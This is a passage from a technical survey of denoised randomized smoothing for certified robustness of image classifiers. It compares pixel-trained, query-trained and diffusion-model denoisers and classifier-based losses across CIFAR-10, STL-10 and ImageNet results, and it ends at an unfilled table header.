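| Exact gradients, no autoencoder | 35.83% | 21.61% | 81.67% | 68.87% |
| Exact gradients, autoencoder | 43.99% | 34.85% | 63.40% | 53.60% |
| Coordinate-wise queries, autoencoder | 35.78% | 26.70% | 52.80% | 43.13% |

On STL-10, the query-only method matched the certified accuracy of full-access training without an autoencoder at radius 0.25 and beat it at radius 0.5, but its standard accuracy was lower (45.67% against 53.36%). Estimating the gradient from 576 random directions without an autoencoder gave certified accuracies of only 21.50% and 9.58% at those radii.

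On the ImageNet subset, adding the autoencoder lowered certified accuracy by 18 points at radius 0.25, even with exact gradients. Estimating the gradients lowered it by another 11 points. Zhang and colleagues lacked the computing power for the full dataset. One epoch on just the subset's 38,472 training images takes about 44 million queries.

### Replacing the denoiser with a U-Net

Verma and colleagues attributed the poorer results on larger images to the denoiser. They replaced DnCNN with RDUNet, a U-Net, because its skip connections preserve fine detail. They trained it from scratch with cross-entropy and two other losses. One compares the directions of the classifier's output vectors for the clean and denoised images. The other, maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), measures how much the distributions of clean and denoised images differ.

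Their certified accuracies for query-only access are below. Zhang and colleagues' method appears as Verma and colleagues reran it, with the autoencoder and coordinate-wise queries:

| Method | CIFAR-10, radius 0.25 | CIFAR-10, radius 0.5 | STL-10, radius 0.25 | STL-10, radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 53.45% | 33.21% | 33.41% | 26.10% |
| RDUNet, random directions, no autoencoder | 58.92% | 38.31% | 47.83% | 40.32% |
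| RDUNet, coordinate-wise, autoencoder | 61.32% | 42.90% | 57.93% | 47.31% |

On CIFAR-10, the best of these results matches that of the Gaussian-trained classifier in the same paper, which reached 61.20% and 43.23%. The method also worked about as well on a VGG-16 and a vision transformer.

The U-Net may account for less of the improvement than the paper's title suggests. With the autoencoder and cross-entropy alone, RDUNet reached 54.90% at radius 0.25 and 36.01% at radius 0.5, almost exactly what Zhang and colleagues had published for DnCNN. Most of the gain came when Verma and colleagues added the MMD loss. They describe this loss as comparing the classifier's outputs, but their formula refers to its "features". If these are activations inside the network, a defender who can only query the classifier could not obtain them.

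The result without an autoencoder is harder to explain. RDUNet reached 58.92% with 192 random directions, compared with 18.12% for DnCNN. Verma and colleagues attribute this to the variance of RDUNet's gradient estimates, which was about a third of DnCNN's. But the expected error is 16 times the squared length of the gradient for either network, so the lower variance may only mean that RDUNet's gradients were smaller. More queries always helped in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, but with the autoencoder, Verma and colleagues' certified accuracy at radius 0.75 fell from 30.23% with 20 queries per image to 23.21% with 192. The paper gives no error bars that might show whether this drop is due to chance.

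RDUNet doesn't reduce the number of queries. Verma and colleagues also trained for 600 epochs, and their coordinate-wise formula uses a step up and a step down along each coordinate, which doubles the number of queries for CIFAR-10 to about 11.5 billion.

### Dropping the autoencoder

In *DeepZero*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023) instead removed the autoencoder on the ImageNet subset. They trained a DnCNN with the MSE loss for 90 epochs, without queries. They then used queries to score how much each of its weights mattered for further training. Nearly all of the top 5% were in the first and last layers, so they fine-tuned only the last layer for 20 epochs, estimating the gradient for its weights one coordinate at a time.

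With 1,152 queries per gradient estimate, as in Zhang and colleagues' method, they certified 76.61% of images at radius 0.25 and 61.80% at radius 0.5. Zhang and colleagues' method had certified 52.80% and 43.13%, and training with full access to the classifier had certified 81.67% and 68.87%. If each training image needs 1,152 queries per epoch, the 20 epochs take about 0.9 billion queries.

This result also weakens the idea that pretraining on pixels leaves the denoiser stuck in a poor optimum, because a pretrained denoiser came within seven points of the result with full access. However, Chen and colleagues don't report how well their denoiser did before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning with queries changed only its last layer, at a learning rate that started at 10⁻⁵ and fell tenfold every four epochs, so the pixel-trained denoiser may account for most of the 76.61%. Zhang and colleagues' tables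 don't include an MSE-only denoiser either. On CIFAR-10, Salman and colleagues' results offer a partial comparison, since their MSE denoisers certified at most 20% at radius 0.5, against 35.50% for the denoiser trained with queries. On the ImageNet subset, neither paper shows how much the queries added to what the MSE loss had already achieved.

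## Do stronger denoisers trained only on pixels make the classifier-based losses unnecessary?

With stronger denoisers, the classifier-based losses are no longer needed to reach most of the certified accuracy that Salman and colleagues reported in 2020. Placed in front of the same frozen ResNets, a denoiser trained only on pixels matched their best CIFAR-10 results up to a radius of 1.0 and beat their ImageNet results at every radius. A classifier-based loss might still improve the stronger denoiser, and pixel-only denoisers still do poorly at high noise levels.

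Salman and colleagues concluded that the MSE loss was not the best way to train a denoiser for certification, but their MSE denoisers were small networks with little training.

### One step of a diffusion model

Diffusion models are image generators. To train one, researchers take a clean image x, pick a noise level at random and mix in Gaussian noise ε:

x_t = √α_t · x + √(1 − α_t) · ε, where ε ~ N(0, I)

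The timestep t sets the noise level, and α_t falls from nearly 1 towards 0 as t rises. The network takes x_t and t and predicts the noise as ε_θ, with the squared error ‖ε − ε_θ‖² as its loss. To generate a picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little of it in each of many steps.

A defender needs only one step, because rearranging the formula gives an estimate of the clean image:

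x̂ = (x_t − √(1 − α_t) · ε_θ) / √α_t

Substituting the definition of x_t gives the pixel error x̂ − x = σ(ε − ε_θ), where σ² = (1 − α_t)/α_t, so the loss on the noise is the MSE loss divided by σ². At any single noise level, both losses are minimized when x̂ is the posterior mean. Training does not use the classifier, as with any MSE denoiser.

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, used a published diffusion model in this way and called the method diffusion denoised smoothing. The defender finds the timestep that matches σ, adds the noise, multiplies the result by √α_t, and runs the network once. Their model expects pixel values from −1 to 1, so σ = 0.25 on the usual scale becomes 0.5. The matching α_t is 0.8, so the defender multiplies the noisy image by 0.894. The same network works for every noise level, whereas Salman and colleagues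 trained a separate denoiser for each.

A score-based model, a close relative of the diffusion model, leads to the same denoiser. It estimates the score ∇ log p_σ(y), the direction in which a noisy image y becomes more probable. Differentiating the Gaussian density around a clean image x gives a factor of (x − y)/σ². Averaging over all the clean images that could lie behind y then gives

E[x | y] = y + σ² ∇ log p_σ(y)

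Knowing the score is thus enough to compute the posterior mean. *Provable Robust Classification via Learned Smoothed Densities* (2020) already applied this formula to certified classification, and noted that a pretrained classifier is not the best choice for the highest provable accuracy.

### The 2020 classifiers with a new denoiser

Lee (2021), in *Provable Defense by Denoised Smoothing with Learned Score Function*, ran the most direct test. He kept the frozen ResNet-110 that Salman and colleagues had released and PyTorch's ResNet-50, and certified with the same 10,000 copies per image. Only the denoiser changed. For each dataset he trained one score network, NCSNv2, on 20 noise levels from σ = 0.05 to σ = 1.0. The table compares his certified accuracy with the best full-access results from 2020, in percent:

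| Radius | CIFAR-10, Lee | CIFAR-10, 2020 | ImageNet, Lee | ImageNet, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 60 | 56 | 56 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 42 | 41 | 41 | 33 |
| 0.75 | 28 | 28 | 30 | 20 |
| 1.0 | 19 | 19 | 24 | 14 |
| 1.25 | 11 | 16 | 17 | 11 |
| 1.5 | 6 | 13 | 11 | 6 |

On CIFAR-10, denoisers trained only on pixels performed about as well as those trained through the classifier up to a radius of 1.0. Beyond that, the classifier-trained denoisers did better, although both were close to chance at 1.5. Lee presented the work at a workshop, and the tables have no error bars, so the four-point lead at radius 0.25 may be partly luck.

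The ImageNet lead is larger and appears at all six radii. But it comes from comparing a well-trained pixel denoiser with a hastily trained stability-loss denoiser, since Salman and colleagues never trained with the stability loss from scratch on ImageNet. The Gaussian-trained ResNet-50 is still well ahead of both.

A defender with query-only access gains the most, because Lee's denoiser doesn't depend on what the defender knows about the classifier. At radii 0.25 and 0.5 on CIFAR-10, it beat both the denoisers trained with surrogate classifiers and Zhang and colleagues' query-trained denoiser, without using any training queries.

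One score network also handled Laplace and uniform noise. The one-step formula holds only for Gaussian noise, so for the other two Lee used a procedure with many small steps, which gave guarantees in the ℓ1 norm (the sum of absolute pixel changes). This partly answers the NeurIPS reviewer who thought that each kind of noise would need its own denoiser.

### Larger networks on both sides

Carlini and colleagues changed the classifier as well as the denoiser. On CIFAR-10 they put a diffusion model with 50 million weights in front of a vision transformer (ViT) that had first been trained on the much larger ImageNet-21k collection. They also tried a Wide-ResNet that had seen only CIFAR-10 images. The certified accuracies, in percent, are:

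| Radius | 2020 full access, ResNet-110 | Diffusion model, Wide-ResNet | Diffusion model, ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 56 | 70.6 | 76.7 |
| 0.5 | 41 | 55.7 | 63.0 |
| 0.75 | 28 | 40.0 | 45.3 |
| 1.0 | 19 | 26.1 | 32.1 |

On ImageNet they used a diffusion model with 552 million weights and a BEiT transformer with 88.6% accuracy on clean images. Certified accuracy was 71.1% at radius 0.5, 54.3% at 1.0 and 38.1% at 1.5, each more than double the 2020 figure. The best earlier classifier trained specially for smoothing had reached 57% at radius 0.5.

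Some of the CIFAR-10 improvement comes from certifying with more copies of each image, since Carlini and colleagues drew 100,000 instead of 10,000. In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) reran the ViT pipeline with 10,000 copies. Using the best noise level at each radius, they got certified accuracies of 57.0% at radius 0.5, 38.2% at 0.75 and 28.6% at 1.0. Their standard accuracy was also 1.5 points lower than Carlini and colleagues', so the number of copies may not explain the whole difference. With these figures, the lead over the 2020 results at radius 0.5 is 16 points instead of 22.

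### Which change raised the accuracy?

The classifier accounts for part of the gain. With the same diffusion model as the denoiser, the ViT's certified accuracy was five to seven points higher than the Wide-ResNet's, although its clean accuracy is less than three points higher (97.9% against 95.2%). Carlini and colleagues attribute this to the ViT's greater tolerance for distortions from denoising. Lee also found that more accurate classifiers had higher certified accuracy behind the same denoiser, and thought this was because he had not fitted the denoiser to a particular classifier.

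Extra training images don't explain the denoiser's strength on CIFAR-10, since the diffusion model saw only CIFAR-10. The range of noise levels does explain some of it. Carlini and colleagues trained seven diffusion models on different ranges and kept the ViT fixed. The figures below are the percentages of denoised images that it classified correctly, without certification:

| Noise levels used in training | Tested at σ = 0.25 | Tested at σ = 0.5 | Tested at σ = 1.0 |
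|---|---|---|---|
| Only the level tested | 79.0 | 60.1 | 35.5 |
| 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0 | 81.6 | 68.1 | 43.0 |
| All levels from 0 to 1.0 | 84.0 | 71.6 | 46.0 |
| The full diffusion range | 85.5 | 72.3 | 44.8 |

A denoiser trained at a single noise level is a much larger version of the ordinary MSE denoisers of 2020. Training on the full range of noise levels added 6 to 12 points. Lee saw the same effect with his score network. He explains that heavy noise spreads the training examples into regions that lightly noised images rarely reach, so the network learns to handle those regions too.

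Neither Lee nor Carlini and colleagues ran an experiment that separates the effects of network size, architecture and length of training. Salman and colleagues' DnCNN had only about a hundredth as many weights as the CIFAR-10 diffusion model. To learn whether the classifier-based losses are still useful, one would compare a small and a large denoiser in front of the same classifier, training each once on pixels and once through the classifier. Salman and colleagues tested both versions of the small denoiser, and Lee tested the large one trained on pixels. Because no one tested the large one trained through the classifier, Lee's results show that a large pixel-trained denoiser can replace a small one trained through the classifier, but not how much the large one would gain from the stability loss.

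### Why better denoising does not remove the problem at high noise

A bigger network with more training brings the denoiser's output closer to the posterior mean, but it can't improve on the posterior mean itself.

In 2020, pixel denoisers probably still had a lot of room to improve. A small DnCNN makes errors that a better denoiser would avoid, and training it through the classifier can reduce the errors that matter most for the label. A strong pixel denoiser makes fewer such errors, so the stability loss has less to correct. At low σ, correcting these errors accounts for nearly all of the stability loss's benefit, but at high σ even a perfect MSE denoiser returns a blurred average of plausible images.

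In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia and colleagues denoised 3,000 noisy CIFAR-10 images in one step and found that the results drifted further from the originals as σ grew, in both ℓ2 and perceptual distance. They attribute this to errors in the network's noise estimate, but even an ideal network would make such errors, because the noisy image doesn't reveal exactly which part of it is noise. They expect a stability loss to work better than squared error, but think retraining a diffusion model with it would take too much compute, so they adapt the classifier instead.

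An experiment by Carlini and colleagues gives an idea of what the averaging costs. Instead of one step, they used the EDM sampler, which takes 18 small steps without adding any fresh noise and ends at one sharp image. The percentages of denoised images that the frozen classifiers got right were:

| Classifier | Denoising | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide-ResNet | One step | 81.3 | 64.0 | 35.8 |
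| Wide-ResNet | EDM sampler | 85.0 | 73.0 | 53.8 |
| ViT | One step | 84.9 | 71.6 | 50.8 |
| ViT | EDM sampler | 86.1 | 73.1 | 54.0 |

For the Wide-ResNet, the sampler's advantage grows from 4 points at σ = 0.25 to 18 at σ = 1.0, so the noisy images contained label information that this classifier could not extract from the one-step output. The ViT gains only about 3 points at σ = 1.0, so a classifier that handles blurred images well has less need for a denoiser tailored to it. The sampler was never trained through either classifier, so a classifier-based loss is not the only way to recover the lost accuracy. However, the sampler needs 35 passes through the diffusion model for every noisy copy, and Carlini and colleagues report only its accuracy on denoised images, not its certified accuracy.

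Ordinary multi-step denoising works worse than one-step denoising because it adds new noise at every step. At σ = 1.0, the multi-step image looked more photorealistic than the one-step image but often showed a different object. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) also found that, on ImageNet at σ between 1.0 and 2.0, the variance from extra steps systematically lowered accuracy on clean images.

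Carlini and colleagues attribute their weaker results at large radii to such invented content, but blur is the likelier cause, because those results come from one-step denoising, which they say gives faithful but blurry images. On ImageNet they reached 13.1% certified accuracy at radius 3.0, against 23.4% for the best specially trained classifier.

The CIFAR-10 results at large radii fit this too. In Sun and colleagues' rerun, the ViT pipeline reached 19.5% certified accuracy at radius 1.25 and 11.2% at 1.5, while Salman and colleagues' far smaller networks had reached 16% and 13%. The results at 1.5 are too close to chance to rank the two, but the newer pipeline's large lead at small radii does not extend to these larger ones.

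### What heavy denoising does to clean images

Raising σ is the only way to certify large radii, and the resulting damage isn't limited to classification. Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Classification*, put a pretrained diffusion model in front of DINOv2, a general-purpose vision network, and added a small output network for each of four tasks. They denoised unattacked images at a low and a high noise setting. If the diffusion model uses the linear noise schedule usual for its type, these correspond to σ of about 0.02 and 1.0. The results for the largest DINOv2 model they tested were:

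| Task and measure | No denoising | Low noise | High noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, accuracy | 97.5% | 98.0% | 83.5% |
| Segmentation, overlap with the true regions | 76.9% | 77.0% | 63.2% |
| Depth estimation, error (lower is better) | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.66 |
| Image retrieval, mean average precision | 88.9% | 88.6% | 66.5% |

Depth estimation suffered most, with an error 57% higher. Smaller versions of DINOv2 also lost about 14 points of classification accuracy, so using a bigger DINOv2 did not help. In one example, the denoiser removed a boat from the picture, and the segmentation map was empty.

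These measurements use clean images without a vote over many noisy copies, and voting would probably recover some of the accuracy. Belousov and colleagues also tested attacks but did not certify anything. High-noise denoising withstood all of their attacks. At the low-noise setting, one attack that didn't take the denoiser into account cut a DINOv2 model's classification accuracy to 2.2%. A defender therefore can't avoid the damage from denoising by choosing a tiny σ.

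The four tasks also show that a pixel-trained denoiser can serve any network that takes images as input, an advantage a classifier-trained one may lack. A stability loss trains the denoiser to preserve a label, but an image can keep its label and still have the wrong outlines or distances. To use such a loss for segmentation or depth, a defender would need to compute it through that task's own network, and perhaps train a separate denoiser for each task.

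### Certified accuracy in 2025

Sun and colleagues still denoised images in one step with the same pretrained diffusion models. Their contribution was to choose σ separately for each image. A second smoothed network first predicts which σ will give the image its largest certified radius, and the classifier then uses that σ. Because the proof requires σ to stay constant around the image, the certificate holds within the smaller of two radii, one for the choice of σ and one for the class label. Choosing σ this way raised computing time by about 60%.

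Their ImageNet results, all with 10,000 copies per image, include a rerun of Carlini and colleagues' pipeline. The figures are certified accuracies in percent, and radius 0 is standard accuracy:

| Pipeline | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen classifier, σ = 0.5 | 74.4 | 64.4 | 52.4 | 34.8 | 0.0 |
| Frozen classifier, σ = 1.0 | 56.0 | 47.8 | 37.4 | 29.4 | 24.0 |
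| Frozen classifier, σ chosen per image | 67.8 | 54.6 | 40.4 | 28.0 | 15.6 |
| Fine-tuned classifier, σ chosen per image | 74.0 | 60.6 | 48.0 | 33.6 | 17.0 |

Sun and colleagues report gains of 9% to 17% at radii from 0.5 to 1.5, but these are relative gains over an earlier method that also varies σ. The 2022 pipeline with σ fixed at 0.5 has the highest accuracy in the table at every radius up to 1.5, even though its denoiser was not trained through a classifier and its classifier was not adapted to denoised images. It cannot certify any image at radius 2.0, because the largest radius it can certify with 10,000 copies at σ = 0.5 is about 1.6. Choosing σ for each image lets one system certify images at radius 2.0 as well, but lowers accuracy by a few points at smaller radii.

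## Which losses through the classifier have been tried since 2020, and what do they add?

Later researchers kept the basic step of the stability loss (STAB), which passes the denoised image through the frozen classifier and uses the output to update the denoiser. They changed the target, the training images, or the rule for which images count toward the loss. These changes help most when training images are scarce. With 500 CIFAR-10 images, extra losses raised certified accuracy at radius 0.25 from 9% to 27%. With the full training set and a large diffusion model as the denoiser, they mostly added one to four percentage points.

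### Training on 500 images

A company may publish a classifier's weights but keep most of its training images private. Nayak and colleagues therefore used 1% of the CIFAR-10 training set to train a DnCNN denoiser for a frozen ResNet-110. They trained at σ = 0.25 with Salman and colleagues' 600-epoch schedule.

STAB alone overfitted badly. The smoothed classifier's standard accuracy was 20.6%, and it certified 4.6% of test images at radius 0.25. The denoiser trained on the same 500 images in every epoch, with only the noise changing, so it generalized poorly to other images.

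The usual remedies helped a little. Penalizing large weights raised the two figures to 27.8% and 7.8%, and random crops and flips raised them further, to 29.8% and 9.2%. Heavier changes to the training images worsened the results, and the strongest combination certified only 3.0% at radius 0.25. Nayak and colleagues suspect that the frozen classifier misclassifies strongly altered images and then gives the denoiser misleading gradients.

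They instead generated two extra images from each original x:

1. Run an ordinary adversarial attack to find a small alteration that changes the classifier's answer. The result, x_b, is a "boundary" image because it usually lies just across the border between two classes.
2. Mix the classifier's logits for x and x_b. Then start from x and adjust its pixels until the classifier's logits match the mixture. This gives an "interpolated" image, x_int.

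Both steps use the classifier's gradients, but the defender only has to do them once because the classifier never changes. The full loss is

L = L_STAB − 4 L_cos + 4 L_MMD + L_disc

The first term is the stability loss on the original images. The second compares logits, written B(·):

L_cos = E [cos(B(D(x_b + δ)), B(x)) + cos(B(D(x_int + δ)), B(x))]

The cosine of two vectors is 1 when they point in the same direction, and training raises the cosine because it has a minus sign in the full loss. Both targets are the logits of the original image, so the denoiser has to return an image that has crossed the decision boundary to its original class. The target includes the classifier's relative scores for all the classes as well as its top label.

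L_MMD is the maximum mean discrepancy between the features of the denoised generated images and those of the clean originals, both taken from the classifier's second-to-last layer. L_disc adds a small discriminator network that learns to tell the features of clean images from those of denoised ones. The gradient changes sign before it reaches the denoiser, so the denoiser learns to make the two sets of features indistinguishable.

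The table shows certified accuracy in percent as Nayak and colleagues added each part:

| Training on 500 images | Radius 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAB alone | 20.6 | 4.6 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| STAB, weight penalty, crops and flips | 29.8 | 9.2 | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| + cosine loss, boundary images only | 31.6 | 7.8 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| + cosine loss, boundary and interpolated images | 48.8 | 22.0 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
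| + discriminator | 54.0 | 26.0 | 6.8 | 1.8 |
| + MMD | 57.6 | 27.2 | 9.2 | 2.2 |

Most of the gain came with the interpolated images. Boundary images alone slightly lowered certified accuracy at radii 0.25 and 0.5. They were still useful as a starting point for interpolation, because mixing the logits of random pairs from the same class instead, with the rest of the method unchanged, gave only 52.5% standard accuracy and 20.3% certified accuracy at radius 0.25.

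The figures in the table are all multiples of 0.2, which suggests 500 test images, so the MMD term's gain at radius 0.25 would amount to six images. Changing the attack used for the boundary images moved standard accuracy by up to four points. The overall improvement is much larger than this variation, but it is uncertain how much each of the last two terms contributes.

Even the full method reaches less than half the 56% certified accuracy that Salman and colleagues reached at radius 0.25 with all the training images. Its advantage over STAB shrinks as the training set grows and is small with the full set. Retraining the classifier was not an alternative, because one trained from scratch on noisy copies of the 500 images did no better than guessing.

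The experiments don't compare the extra losses with an obvious alternative, training a denoiser with the MSE loss on other photographs. Photographs of everyday objects are plentiful, so the extra losses are most relevant to classifiers for unusual images, such as medical scans, where a defender can't easily find more of them.

When the classifier could only be queried, Nayak and colleagues used a published model-copying technique to train a surrogate on its answers, then trained the denoiser through the surrogate with the same losses. For a hidden AlexNet classifier, surrogates based on ResNet-18 and on a half-sized AlexNet both gave results close to those with full access at radii 0 and 0.25.

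On CIFAR-10, denoisers trained with Salman and colleagues' surrogates did much worse than those trained with full access to the classifier. Those surrogates had learned the same task independently, whereas a copy learns the hidden classifier's answers, including its mistakes, so its gradients are probably more similar to the classifier's. But the two experiments also differ in the amount of training data, and a small gap between a copy and full access is easier to achieve when full access itself gives low certified accuracy. Nayak and colleagues don't report how many queries the copying needs.

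### Fine-tuning a diffusion denoiser through the classifier

Work on off-the-shelf diffusion denoisers did not establish how much a large pixel-trained denoiser would gain from the classifier's gradients. Jeong and Shin (2023), in *Multi-scale Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*, tested this with the same diffusion models that Carlini and colleagues used. The frozen classifier was a vision transformer with 98.1% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images.

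Jeong and Shin distinguish two kinds of error in a smoothed classifier. In over-smoothing, the noise destroys so much of the image that the classifier assigns no class to more than half of the noisy copies. In over-confidence, the classifier assigns most of the denoised copies to the same wrong class, for example because the denoiser has learned to associate a background with a particular object. CERTIFY abstains in the first case but may certify a wrong label in the second. STAB treats both the same way, pulling every denoised copy towards its target label.

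Their first loss is the Brier loss, the squared distance between the classifier's probabilities and the ideal answer:

L_Brier = E ‖F(D(x + δ)) − e_y‖²

The vector e_y has a 1 for the true label y and a 0 for every other class. The loss skips any copy that the classifier assigns to a wrong class with probability above one half. Because the loss uses true labels, it is closer to the classification loss (CLF) than to STAB.

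Because it squares the errors in the class probabilities, the Brier loss gives less weight than cross-entropy to copies that the classifier already labels correctly. Suppose the true class has a probability of 0.9 and a single other class has the rest. Raising the 0.9 to 0.99 lowers cross-entropy by 0.095 but the Brier loss by only 0.02. The vote counts only the winning class of each copy, so pushing the true class's probability towards 1 on these copies does little to increase the certified radius.

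The second loss, anti-consistency, deals with over-confidence. The defender makes two noisy copies of the same image and denoises both. If the classifier gives them the same wrong label, with probability vectors p₁ and p₂, the loss is

L_AC = ‖p₁ − sg(p₁)‖² + ‖p₂‖²

Training treats the argument of sg as a constant. Jeong and Shin intend the first term to hold one prediction in place, but as written its value and gradient are both zero, so only the second term has any effect. With ten classes, ‖p₂‖² falls from 1 for a fully confident prediction to 0.1 when all probabilities are equal. Training therefore makes the second prediction less certain, which splits the vote and makes CERTIFY more likely to abstain.

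The loss doesn't pull these copies towards the true label because the denoiser may have produced a good picture of another class. Training the denoiser to change such a picture could reduce robustness for images that really belong to that class.

The complete objective on CIFAR-10 is the original diffusion loss plus 0.01 × (L_Brier + L_AC). Unlike Salman and colleagues' fine-tuning with STAB, this objective keeps a term that holds the output close to the clean image. The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, in percent, with 10,000 copies per image:

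| σ | Denoiser | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Pixels only | 89.5 | 59.8 | – | – | – |
| 0.25 | Fine-tuned | 90.3 | 61.9 | – | – | – |
| 0.5 | Pixels only | 75.3 | 50.6 | 31.0 | 14.3 | – |
| 0.5 | Fine-tuned | 75.1 | 53.3 | 32.5 | 15.3 | – |
| 1.0 | Pixels only | 48.6 | 32.5 | 21.9 | 11.8 | 6.4 |
| 1.0 | Fine-tuned | 52.6 | 36.7 | 24.9 | 16.1 | 8.8 |

The gains are largest at σ = 1.0 and at most about two points at σ = 0.25, as expected if a strong pixel-trained denoiser leaves little to correct at low noise.

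The frozen classifier with its denoiser also did better than the same transformer fine-tuned on noisy images, which reached 55.3% certified accuracy at radius 0.5 with σ = 0.25. In 2020, training the classifier on noise had served as the practical upper limit for comparison. Part of the reversal comes from the denoiser's 50 million extra weights, and the noisy fine-tuning lasted only 50 epochs.

Jeong and Shin also tested ordinary cross-entropy in place of the Brier loss, which amounts to applying CLF to a diffusion denoiser. They ran this test in a cascade that starts at σ = 1.0 and moves to 0.5 and then 0.25 whenever no class has a clear majority. The average certified radius, counting wrong answers as zero, was 0.579 with the pixel-trained denoiser, 0.605 with cross-entropy and 0.666 with the Brier loss. The choice of loss therefore mattered more than simply training with the classifier's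 gradients.

Used alone in the cascade, the anti-consistency loss cut the share of test images with a confident wrong answer from 14.5% to 11.4%, but the average certified radius fell to 0.566. Fine-tuning with both losses increased the average radius to 0.645, but it did not reduce the over-confidence that motivated the combined objective. The share of confident wrong answers was 16.8%, higher than before any fine-tuning.

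Jeong and Shin's most striking result on ImageNet is a rise in standard accuracy from 30.6% to 72.5%. Most of the gain comes from the cascade, which reached 69.0% with the original denoiser. Fine-tuning the denoiser added the other 3.5 points. It also raised certified accuracy by 1.6 points at radius 0.5 and by 0.9 points at radii 1.0 and 1.5, but lowered it by half a point at radius 2.0.

The ImageNet run took about four days on eight V100 GPUs, or some 770 GPU-hours, and covered every noise level. Salman and colleagues needed about a quarter as much GPU time for each noise level. The fine-tuning lasted only 50,000 steps of 64 images each, or about two and a half passes through ImageNet's training set, compared with 128 passes in the CIFAR-10 run. A longer run might have added more.

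### Matching features instead of labels

A denoiser trained to preserve a label may discard details that other tasks need. Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Feature-Space Smoothing*, replaced the label with the output of a frozen encoder, a network that turns an image into a list of numbers called features. Classifiers, image search and models that answer questions about pictures can all use the same features. Their denoiser P is a U-Net with about 10 million weights, and its loss is

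L_P = E [1 − cos(f_e(P(x + δ)), f_e(x))] + λ E ‖x − P(x + δ)‖

where f_e is the encoder and λ sets the weight of the pixel term. Training needs no labels, but it does need the encoder's gradients. The loss resembles the one that Liao and colleagues computed on a classifier's internal activations, but Xia and colleagues use Gaussian noise and keep a pixel term throughout training.

They also prove a guarantee for the features themselves. The smoothed encoder averages the features over many noisy copies, after scaling each feature vector to length 1. Let S be half of one plus the average cosine between the features of the noisy copies and those of the clean image. S lies between 0 and 1, like the probability pA in randomized smoothing, and the same worst-case argument limits how fast it can fall. If an attacker moves the image by an ℓ2 distance of at most r, the cosine between the smoothed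 features and the clean ones is at least

2Φ(Φ⁻¹(S) − r/σ) − 1

With σ = 0.5 and an average cosine of 0.9, S is 0.95, and the guaranteed cosine stays above 0.5 up to r = 0.49.

When the pipeline includes the denoiser, the cosine part of the training loss equals 2(1 − S), averaged over images. Training therefore directly improves S, which determines the certificate, whereas STAB only bounds pA.

Certifying an answer also requires a margin between the best candidate and its rivals. Suppose each candidate answer has its own vector. Let a_y and a_k be the cosines between the clean features and the vectors of the winner and a rival, and let ρ be the cosine between those two vectors. The winner keeps its lead as long as the cosine between the attacked features and the clean ones exceeds

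γ = √(1 − (a_y − a_k)² / (2(1 − ρ)))

If two captions have a similarity of ρ = 0.8 and the winner leads by 0.1, γ is 0.987. The average cosine under noise would have to exceed γ before any radius could be certified.

Xia and colleagues tested three encoders trained on images and text: CLIP, SigLIP 2 and EVA-CLIP. They added a second network, the mapper, which corrects the features after the encoder. The table separates the two additions for CLIP at σ = 0.5, with certified accuracy in percent on 50 ImageNet classes:

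| Added to the frozen encoder | Radius 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 45.3 | 37.0 | 25.3 | 6.6 |
| Mapper | 52.1 | 42.9 | 34.2 | 29.8 |
| Denoiser | 70.1 | 61.5 | 52.1 | 46.7 |
| Both | 79.0 | 72.6 | 63.6 | 50.0 |

The denoiser accounts for most of the gain. Xia and colleagues did not compare it with one trained on pixels alone, so we can't tell from the table how much the cosine term contributed. They trained on 5,000 images from the same 50 classes used for testing, which makes the task far easier than the usual one with 1,000 classes. They estimated S from 10,000 noisy copies but describe no lower confidence bound for it, as they do for their ordinary randomized smoothing baseline, so the certified radii may be slightly too large.

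The same denoisers and mappers were also used for a search task, in which the encoder picked the right caption for a photograph from the MS COCO collection. With SigLIP 2 at σ = 0.25, accuracy on unattacked images was 67.7% without noise and 60.1% with it, but certified accuracy at radius 0.25 was only 20.6%. Many captions are similar, so the margins between them are narrow. A feature loss lets one denoiser work for several tasks, but the certificate depends on how well separated the answers are in each task.

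Xia and colleagues then put the smoothed encoder inside LLaVA-1.5, a model that answers questions about images, and attacked it with changes of up to 16 brightness levels out of 255 per pixel. Under one of the strongest attacks, image classification accuracy was 3.8% with no defense. Averaging the features of eight noisy copies raised it to 70.4%, adding the denoiser raised it to 76.2%, and adding the mapper as well raised it to 87.2%. These accuracies were measured against particular attacks and are not certified. Most of the protection seems to have come from the noise and the averaging, which need no trained denoiser.

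### Adapting the classifier instead

A defender with full access can leave the denoiser alone and fine-tune the classifier on denoised images. Jeong and Shin compared the two approaches on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, using the same transformer and diffusion model. The figures are certified accuracies in percent:

| What they fine-tuned | Radius 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
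| Neither | 75.3 | 62.0 | 50.6 | 39.3 | 31.0 | 22.9 |
| Denoiser | 75.1 | 64.1 | 53.3 | 42.1 | 32.5 | 25.0 |
| Classifier | 76.0 | 64.7 | 52.7 | 42.1 | 32.4 | 24.4 |
| Both | 75.2 | 64.7 | 53.5 | 43.8 | 32.5 | 25.8 |

Training the denoiser to produce images that suit the classifier gained almost the same amount as training the classifier to handle the denoiser's images, and combining the two added little. Both probably correct much the same mismatch between the denoiser's images and the classifier.

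On ImageNet, the classifier seems to gain more, although the evidence comes from two separate papers. Both vary σ between images and use 10,000 copies per image. The entries are certified accuracies before and after fine-tuning:

| Radius | Denoiser fine-tuned, Jeong and Shin | Classifier fine-tuned, Sun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
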